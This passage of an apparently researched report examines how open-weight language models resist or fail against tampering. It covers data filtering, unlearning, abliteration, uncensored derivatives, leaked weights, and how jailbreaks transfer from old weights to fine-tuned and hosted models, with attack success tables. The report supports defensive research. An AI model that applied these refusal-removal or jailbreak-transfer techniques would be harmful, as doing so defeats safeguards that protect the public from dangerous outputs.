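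TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. An average over 26 attacks can hide a few that worked, and an attacker needs only one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. When they used TAR to protect refusals rather than to hide knowledge, the average attack success rate after tampering was still 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

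Other researchers soon re-examined these methods. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents several case studies and warns against relying too much on such safeguards in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. TAR held up better in tests by Che and colleagues, where only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score by more than ten points. But they considered this unremarkable because the model had lost so much of its general ability.

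More recent defences have been vulnerable to attacks that involve no retraining. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, from 2026, tested two simple attacks on defences designed to survive fine-tuning. Success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The wide range suggests that some of the defences work much better than others.

### Copying only the visible behaviour

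Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs, can make unlearning last. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a model that had undergone unlearning as the teacher and a model with random starting weights as the student. The student learned the behaviour the researchers wanted but not the ability hidden in the teacher.

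This works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. The teacher may still have the dangerous knowledge in its weights, but the student can't learn it if it never affects those outputs. The student's starting point also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained an existing model to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted information, a few steps of fine-tuning still brought the old ability back, because the existing model had started with it.

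Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing power. The researchers therefore propose a method that needs less, called UNDO, which adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. The noise partly destroys the hidden knowledge along with everything else, and the training restores only what appears in the unlearned model's outputs. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs more training to become useful again.

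Many developers already use distillation to make smaller models, so adding an unlearning step beforehand could take little extra work. But the evidence so far is limited. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and fine-tuning attacks of at most 500 steps. The method also depends on the teacher model hiding the knowledge completely, since the student could learn anything that still appears in the teacher's outputs.

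### Leaving the knowledge out of training

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model that never learned a subject resists tampering better than one trained to hide it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how much biology the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. Any document with at least two of those terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that checks whether the text is about the unwanted subject. Over 90% of documents have fewer than two terms and skip the second stage. The whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

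The strictest filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This cut 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage that used higher-quality text. A second version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of the documents there.

The filtered models scored at chance on a version of the biology test that doesn't show the model the answer options, so it can't compare them. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than models protected by circuit breaking. They showed no apparent loss of general abilities.

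The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology papers for 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted learning it, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore much less likely to remove the protection by accident.

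This attack differs from Deeb and Roger's relearning test because the retraining data covered the same subject as the questions. The attacker was trying to teach the model new material, whereas a relearning test is meant only to uncover what the model already knows. Teaching new material takes far more data, but a small organisation could still do it. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands.

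Some researchers think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover relatively harmless knowledge. Data on a real weapon could take more expertise to assemble, but nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could still read and reason about new text. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and access to the abstract.

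A filtered model connected to a search engine could find some of what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about simple facts, but a capable model might help much more with combining and applying what it finds. Their test used short passages that gave the answer away, so it can't settle how much the model adds.

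Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and those facts appear in only a few documents, while it can be rude or go along with a harmful request without having seen any particular document. If they are right, filtering could remove the knowledge that makes some jailbreaks dangerous, but it wouldn't make a model better at refusing.

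### Tests of filtering in 2026

The case for filtering depends partly on whether it still works in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering in that study reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models. That is encouraging, but the largest model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the models in both studies are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

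Another paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), questions what resistance to retraining proves. It rescaled some of the weights in two *Deep Ignorance* models, which left each model's behaviour the same but changed how it responded to further training. After identical retraining on 1,172 examples, the rescaled filtered model scored 8.7 points higher than the original filtered model, while the rescaled unfiltered model scored 17.3 points lower than its original.

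How quickly a model relearns a subject therefore depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it knows. A developer could make an unfiltered model look more resistant without removing anything, and an attacker might make a filtered model easier to teach. The experiment used one simple training method, so the differences may be smaller with other methods. The experiment doesn't overturn the main result of *Deep Ignorance*, which compared models with the same design and similar training, but it means a developer can't treat missing knowledge as a guarantee against tampering.

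Filtering also discards data that could have helped make the model harder to retrain. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use this data during pre-training to suppress the ability more durably, with filtering as the main comparison. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar, adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores, possibly by making the models better at guessing.

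Developers of specialised biology models have already adopted filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the training data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, no one had tested how well such models resist tampering before the paper's own experiments. Results from language models may not apply to biology models, since genomes are very different from scientific papers as data.

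### Which models filtering can protect, and what it costs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the main techniques for making open-weight models safer. The ratings are the best guesses of the institute's technical researchers, who consider two techniques especially important: choosing the training data carefully, and giving auditors full access to a model so they can test what it does after fine-tuning. They are much less confident in current tamper-resistant fine-tuning, which they say attackers can undo in minutes with dozens of examples. The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so it is well informed about filtering training data but is not an independent judge of it.

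Filtering has to happen before a model learns the unwanted material, because deleting the source documents after training doesn't change the model's weights. A developer who discovers the problem later has to train again on filtered data, or at least distil an unlearned model into a new one. Either method produces a new set of weights, and earlier copies keep the old knowledge. Someone who has downloaded the unfiltered model has little reason to switch to its filtered successor unless the successor is so much better at other things that teaching it the missing subject is worth the effort.

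On a hosted service, the developer can retire the old model and offer only the filtered one. It could also give trusted users the missing knowledge through a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A vaccine researcher could then get help that the provider withholds from the public. This works because the model can use whatever text it is given, which is also why filtering is weak in open-weight models.

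The loss of useful knowledge is hard to judge from test scores alone. The heaviest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one document in twelve, including some that the classifier would have kept. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to reduce the waste. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document often contains a few unwanted passages. According to *DETER*, filtering tokens gives a better balance between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping the rest.

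But even a perfect filter would remove some knowledge that doctors and scientists need, because the same virology can help to design a vaccine or a weapon. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* largely miss this loss. When *Deep Ignorance* measured general ability, it left out questions on virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the subject being removed. It included ordinary school and college biology, but a virologist would notice the missing knowledge much sooner than a student would.

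## What happens to downloaded weights when a newer version comes out?

A downloaded model is a file on somebody's disk, so it stays the same after a new release unless its holder alters or replaces it. The developer can't install the new version on anyone's computer or switch the old one off. People still download open-weight models from 2024 in large numbers, and some publish altered copies that rarely refuse a request.

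### Why a fix doesn't reach existing copies

Phones and web browsers regularly check their makers' servers for updates and often install them automatically. Downloaded weights can't do this, because they are only numbers that another program loads. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Fixes reach only downstream developers who choose to adopt them. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so the paper is partly a developer's own account of what it can't control.

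Most people get open weights from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. Many download something other than the developer's own file, such as a mirror, which is an identical copy under another account, or a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it takes up about 4 gigabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

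Suppose version 2 of a model fixes a weakness in version 1. Whoever compressed version 1 has to compress version 2 too, and a company that fine-tuned the compressed copy has to repeat its fine-tuning. The company's customers then have to download the result. If anyone in this chain has lost interest, everyone who depends on them keeps the old weights.

These chains are common. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed and ready-to-tune forms, so many people are building on a republished copy rather than the developer's original release.

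A derivative's name may not reveal which model it came from. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Californian startup called Abliteration launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in August 2026 without many of its safeguards. The new name doesn't mention GLM, so someone who searched for affected models by name after a warning about GLM-5.3 would miss it.

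Even when a fix is easy to install, many people don't install it. Ollama is a popular program for running downloaded models, and its makers release new versions often. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. From October 2025 onward, a 2024 release was the second or third most common version on those servers, although it predates the fix for a known security flaw. These figures cover the software, not the weights, and people who leave a server open to the internet may be unusually careless about updates.

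### How much people still use older versions

Meta's Llama models are the best-documented case. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face and put Llama's cumulative downloads at 323.7 million in September 2025 and 476.0 million by March 2026. Almost a third of the total came in those six months or so, while Meta was releasing few models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the same research group, describes Llama as still by far the most downloaded Western family, though Meta no longer updates or supports it.

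Developers also continue to build on Llama. Its share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, but that was still one of the largest shares after Qwen's. People who use open models through a hosted service have moved on much faster. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some Llama traffic probably remained. This suggests that people who download and adapt models keep using old versions longer than people who can switch by changing a name in their code.

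Some older versions also stay in use on hosted services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 had not fully displaced requests for V3 and R1. A company that has tested its product and adjusted its prompts for one version has good reason to keep using it. The data are a single snapshot, so they can't show how quickly customers switch to newer versions.

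Download counts are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request to Hugging Face's file server, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds one. They also removed unusual spikes only from data up to July 2025, which may exaggerate the growth since then.

Counting methods also differ widely. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, more than Lambert and Brand recorded for all Llama models combined over more than two years. Both counts still show that models from 2024 remained very popular in 2025.

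The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own mid-year report, says that no model released in 2026 had become one of the site's 25 most downloaded by August. theCUBE Research explains that downloads accumulate around small, stable models that companies have already built into their products. Many of these aren't chatbots, including one of the most popular, which turns text into numbers for search engines and has no refusals to bypass.

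None of these figures shows how many people run a version with a weakness that a newer version fixed. The mixed results of Liu and colleagues for Llama 2 and Llama 3 suggest that upgrading wouldn't always help.

### What someone with the weights can do

Someone who has the weights can run the model without a classifier or monitoring by the developer, and can try a jailbreak thousands of times without losing an account. They can also alter the weights so that no jailbreak is needed. Tse and colleagues add that people with the weights can remove the hidden marks some developers use to identify AI-generated text.

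Many open-weight models are vulnerable even before anyone alters them. For the networking and security company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models by sending them only text (*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, 2025). They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran longer conversations in which an automated attacker adapted to the model's replies. The table gives the attack success rates.

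| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 26% |

Chang and colleagues describe the longer attacks as two to ten times as successful, but their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5. They attribute Gemma's low rate to Google's attention to safety. The model's size may matter as much. This Gemma has only one billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks because they can't follow them. Another language model judged the answers, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may have produced both false positives and false negatives. Cisco also sells products that protect against such attacks.

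Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the attacker can also alter the model. In *TamperBench*, a study led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the California research group FAR.AI, they tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They rejected any result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, since an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer reason well.

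Every model failed against at least one attack. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each of the 21 models, the most effective attack had an average score above 0.74. These scores cover only the most effective attack found for each model, so they don't measure how often attacks succeeded overall. Choosing the best of up to 360 attempts also tends to favour lucky results, though an attacker with the weights can make the same choice.

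The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound broader than it was. All 21 models were small by 2026 standards, and five were versions of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The results for those five are the most useful to a developer because they show that the published defences failed, including TAR and circuit breaking, which earlier studies had also defeated.

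Removing refusals no longer takes much skill. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a May 2026 investigation by the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The journalists used a free tool to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered Gemma 3 responded to requests about a chemical attack, produced code for stealing card details and wrote sexual stories about children.

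The investigation shows that the models complied, but it doesn't report whether the technical answers were correct or the code worked. Google replied that this kind of alteration was a known problem for all open models and that it tested its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

By then Google had already released Gemma 4. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the newspaper that he had removed that model's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. If so, releasing a new version gives the developer very little time before weights without safeguards are also available. Weidmann also claimed that, by his own count, people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

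### How common altered copies are

The largest independent count is in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions included words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", then removed image generators and other systems that don't produce text. By September 2025, he had found 8,608 repositories (the pages where people publish model files) from 1,303 accounts, with at least 43.1 million downloads in total.

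The search found 8,608 altered models, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. Their downloads are close to the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The true number of altered models could be higher or lower. The search terms included "roleplay", which would catch some models made for harmless fiction, and the same altered model can appear several times in different compressed forms. But the search would miss altered models described in other words.

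Most of the makers seem to be individuals or small teams. One account held 1,593 of the repositories, and the 20 busiest accounts received 86% of the downloads. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for home computers. The most common model size was about eight billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

To check whether the models behaved as labelled, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. Nearly all the requests were plain questions with no jailbreak. The altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the model had complied on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

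The gap is too large to be a sampling accident, but the exact percentages depend on the choice of models and questions. He favoured large, recent models and selected at most one from each family at a time. Some questions asked for content restricted under Chinese law, such as material that might disturb social stability, which many Western developers never train their models to refuse. He also counted partial answers as compliance.

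The number has probably grown since. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one method, abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration suppresses the internal refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues described. Tse and colleagues note that it takes only one capable person to alter a model and publish the result. People with no technical skill can then download it.

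### What is known about misuse

A large supply of altered models is not evidence that people are causing harm with them. Police can use such models to simulate attacks, and security researchers can use them to study malware. Others object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss, which is why Weidmann wrote his tool.

The public evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to a person planning scam calls. Neither account shows that a crime followed or that the model gave useful help.

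Researchers also have trouble finding the models that criminals use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, calls finding them at scale the biggest barrier to this research. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which suggests that people mostly run them on their own machines, where nobody else sees the requests. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare, though it doesn't support claims that misuse is widespread either.

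### Leaked weights

Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. The leak mattered less after July, when Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

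In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Other people soon merged Miqu with their own models. Mensch suggested in a comment on the page that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he didn't demand the model's removal.

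These are the best-known leaks of language models, and in both cases the weights came from people with authorised access. A leak from a company that relies heavily on classifiers could be more serious, because the leaked weights would not include the classifiers and the company would have had no reason to prepare the model for open release.

### What withdrawal can achieve

A developer can delete a model's weights from its own page, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies. Microsoft researchers deleted WizardLM-2 in April 2024, about a day after releasing it, because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the weights, and several reposted them.

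Hosting sites can do more, because they can remove other people's copies as well as the original. Twenty accounts were responsible for 86% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, so removing a few accounts would make altered models much harder for casual users to find. Determined users would look elsewhere, and Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing for Hugging Face to remove such models. GitHub, which hosts his tool, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but permits code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

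Licences give the developer a legal claim against some users. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses, and anyone who breaks the terms must delete the model if Meta ends the agreement. Meta first has to find out who broke the terms and how. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for its GPT-OSS models and Alibaba for many Qwen models, grants irrevocable copyright permission. A developer who released a model under it can't later order people to stop using that version just because a safer one exists.

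The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so many of the versions people still download are in a transitional period.

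A recall order under the EU AI Act would apply to the provider, who can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. Someone who alters a copy usually wouldn't take over the provider's duties either. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modification that takes ten minutes on ordinary hardware uses far less. The Act can therefore put strong pressure on a company before it releases a model, and on businesses that openly offer one in Europe, but it has little effect on private copies.

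### The case for releasing weights anyway

Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own premises without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model for themselves, and security teams can use one to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a provider. Openness also spreads control over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

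Open weights also let outsiders check what a developer claims. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the models' internals to show how refusal works, and Hossain and colleagues could test the five hardened Llama models because the models' makers had published them. Anyone who downloaded a version can also keep it for comparison, but the public loses access to a hosted version when its provider retires it. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on the Waterloo study, calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability despite the study's results.

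Outsiders can also repair an old model. They can fine-tune it to refuse more reliably, add a classifier or distribute a small addition like the prefix that Arif and colleagues trained. A company that depends on a version its developer has abandoned can make these repairs itself. This is an advantage over a hosted model, which only the provider can fix, but the repairs protect only people who choose to use them.

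In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they became more capable. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a decision can be changed later. New evidence can change the decision about the next open-weight model, but not about those already released. This is a reason to demand more testing before releasing weights than before offering a hosted model.

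Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues report that the company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have fixed a problem for every user or cancelled their release. The startup Abliteration was offering its altered version by the end of the month in which the weights came out.

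## Can old weights be used to attack newer or derived models?

Someone who has an old model's weights can develop an attack on their own computer, where no provider sees the failed attempts, and then try it on a different model. In tests on small models, these attacks work well against models fine-tuned from the same weights. They work less often against newer hosted models, though the published success rates are well above zero.

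### Why an attack can carry over

A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights and usually keeps most of them nearly unchanged, so it may keep the parent's weak points too. Separately trained models may have learned from the same text. Models that share neither weights nor training text may still represent similar inputs in similar ways.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of shared weights from that of shared data in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 small base models, three for each of 25 sets of training data. The three differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, then tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts on all 150 resulting models.

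Two models built on the same base model failed on almost the same prompts. Their failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.811 for models that shared only their training data and 0.779 for models that shared neither, so shared weights mattered much more than shared data.

The strongest jailbreaks, however, worked almost as often on other models. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on another. Those prompts succeeded 99% as often on a model with the same base, and 92% as often on one with a different base and different data. All these models had only a billion parameters and the same safety training, so a large commercial model may share fewer weak points with them.

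Whether attacks developed on old weights work on a new official version may depend largely on whether the developer fine-tuned the old base model again or trained a new one. A model fine-tuned from the same base should tend to fail on the same prompts as its predecessor, while many of the prompts that cause failures would be different for a newly trained base. Companies rarely say which they did.

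In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025, later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He studied the role of internal representations in jailbreak transfer across 20 open-weight models. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. To calculate the similarity of two models, they divided the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

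For each pair of models, the researchers checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was never a poor predictor when the models were highly similar. Among less similar pairs, it sometimes predicted success well and sometimes poorly, so a developer can't assume that an unusual model is safe from other models' jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues then made some models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless questions. In one of the three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the newly trained model worked more often on the other model than they had before the training. The provider of a hosted model would find this hard to prevent by refusing harmful requests, because the training needs only harmless answers. They recommend separate classifiers.

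### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Researchers first found this kind of inheritance in vision models. Many image systems include CLIP, an openly released model that relates pictures to text. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) used only CLIP's image component to alter pictures in ways a person would not notice. The altered pictures impaired more than 20 other models that relied on CLIP to outline regions, detect objects, write captions or answer questions. These attacks only had to cause a wrong answer, which is easier than making a chatbot give a usable harmful one.

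Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether chatbots inherit jailbreaks in a similar way. They took eight open-weight chat models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on five sets of harmless data, covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. The simulated attacker had the parent's weights but could not query the fine-tuned variant while developing the attack. Without a jailbreak, both parents and variants refused nearly all the harmful requests, so fine-tuning alone had not broken the safeguards.

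The study's main measure is the transfer success rate, the share of all attack prompts that succeed on both models:

transfer success rate = (number of prompts that succeed on the parent and on the variant) / (number of prompts)

Suppose an attacker has 100 prompts, of which 80 succeed on the parent and 60 of those 80 also succeed on the variant. The transfer success rate is 60% of all prompts, or 75% if only the prompts that worked on the parent are counted. If 5 of the 20 prompts that failed on the parent worked on the variant, the variant's ordinary attack success rate would be 65%, but the transfer success rate would still be 60%. Because the 60% figure is calculated over all 100 prompts, a low transfer rate can mean that the attack was weak on the parent.

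The table shows rates averaged over each parent's five variants. Only in the Llama 2 7B row, the last column omits a method that scored 40.2%, because the researchers had developed that method's prompts partly on Llama 2 7B.

| Parent | New method, parent known | Best older method, parent known | Best method without the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 28.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.6% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
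| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 78.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0% | 53.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2% | 65.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 85.6% | 70.8% | 21.8% |

The gap between the first and last columns exaggerates the value of knowing the parent, because the columns also use different attack methods. When Tan and colleagues applied their own method to the wrong parent, many transfer rates were still above 60%, though the right parent usually gave the highest rate.

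Fine-tuning offered some protection against one older method. With this method, attacks developed on the parent succeeded only about a third to just over half as often as attacks developed directly on the variant. The new method did better without access to the variant than the older one did with full access.

Compression made little difference. On variants fine-tuned on one of the general datasets, the new method's rates were 62% to 83% at 16 bits per weight, 62% to 86% at 8 bits and 57% to 82% at 4 bits. No variant's rate changed by more than six points, which could be chance with only 100 harmful requests. Preference training after the fine-tuning lowered the rates by 5 to 13 points, but they were still at least 54%.

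The parent models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers made all the variants themselves with a single pass through each dataset. A company's product might differ more from its parent and have a classifier in front of it. The study also includes two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with rates of 52% to 64%. Their fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company retrains all the weights of a model that size.

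Merged models seem to inherit weaknesses too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack can work on many merged models that share a parent, even if every model used in the merges had safety training. Two of the researchers also worked on *One Leak Away*, so this isn't independent confirmation. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because the transfer rate in *A Single Suffix* counts every success on a merged model, whether or not the prompt worked on the model used to develop it.

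### Rearranging the parent before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence for companies that keep their fine-tuned weights private. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges the parent's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. For example, one part of a model computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ acts on each internal unit separately. If P is a table that reorders the units and Pᵀ reverses it, then

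(W₂Pᵀ)σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The defence also rescales some weights and adjusts others to cancel the effect. On variants of four parent models, it reduced average transfer rates from 67–89% to 18–31%. With the best existing defence for each parent, the rates were 47–67%. The researchers saw no noticeable loss in the variants' ordinary abilities.

How the defence works is less clear. The rearranged parent gives the same answer as the original to every prompt, including every jailbreak, so any protection must come from the fine-tuning that follows. Reordering units shouldn't affect ordinary training, since each unit would get the same adjustment in its new position, but rescaling can, as the earlier experiment with rescaled *Deep Ignorance* models showed. The altered training won't necessarily be safer for every model or dataset.

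Companies would also have to redo the fine-tuning for any product they had already built. The defence doesn't suit derivatives with published weights, because an attacker could develop prompts on those directly.

### From an old open model to a newer hosted one

Early attacks transferred well to some hosted models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) recounts that prompts developed on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. But Zou, Wang and colleagues reported a rate below 3% for Claude 2 in the original study, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

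"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggested that GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The later finding that training on another model's answers increases transfer makes this more plausible, but the attacks' success on Claude 1 needs another explanation.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, developed attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, and tried them on other models without adapting them to each target. The average transfer rates were 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, three hosted models from 2025. The averages for the six open-weight models in the same comparison ranged from 41% to 61%.

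The hosted models may have done better because of classifiers, size or different safety training, but Wu and colleagues did not separate these causes. The hosted models they compared are also no longer their companies' best, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

The highest rate, 61%, was for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same developer as the model used to develop the attacks. An inherited weakness doesn't easily explain this, because the rate was only 42% for Qwen2.5-7B, a closer relative, and 56% for Yi-6B, which comes from a different company. Qwen3.5 and Yi were also the easiest of the six open models to attack before the researchers refined their prompts, so much of the apparent transfer may be due to these models being easier to attack in general.

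*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models in the same family tend to have similar weak points, though Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than the Llama 2 models. As with the tests of successive official versions, similar failures don't prove that the newer model inherited them from the older one.

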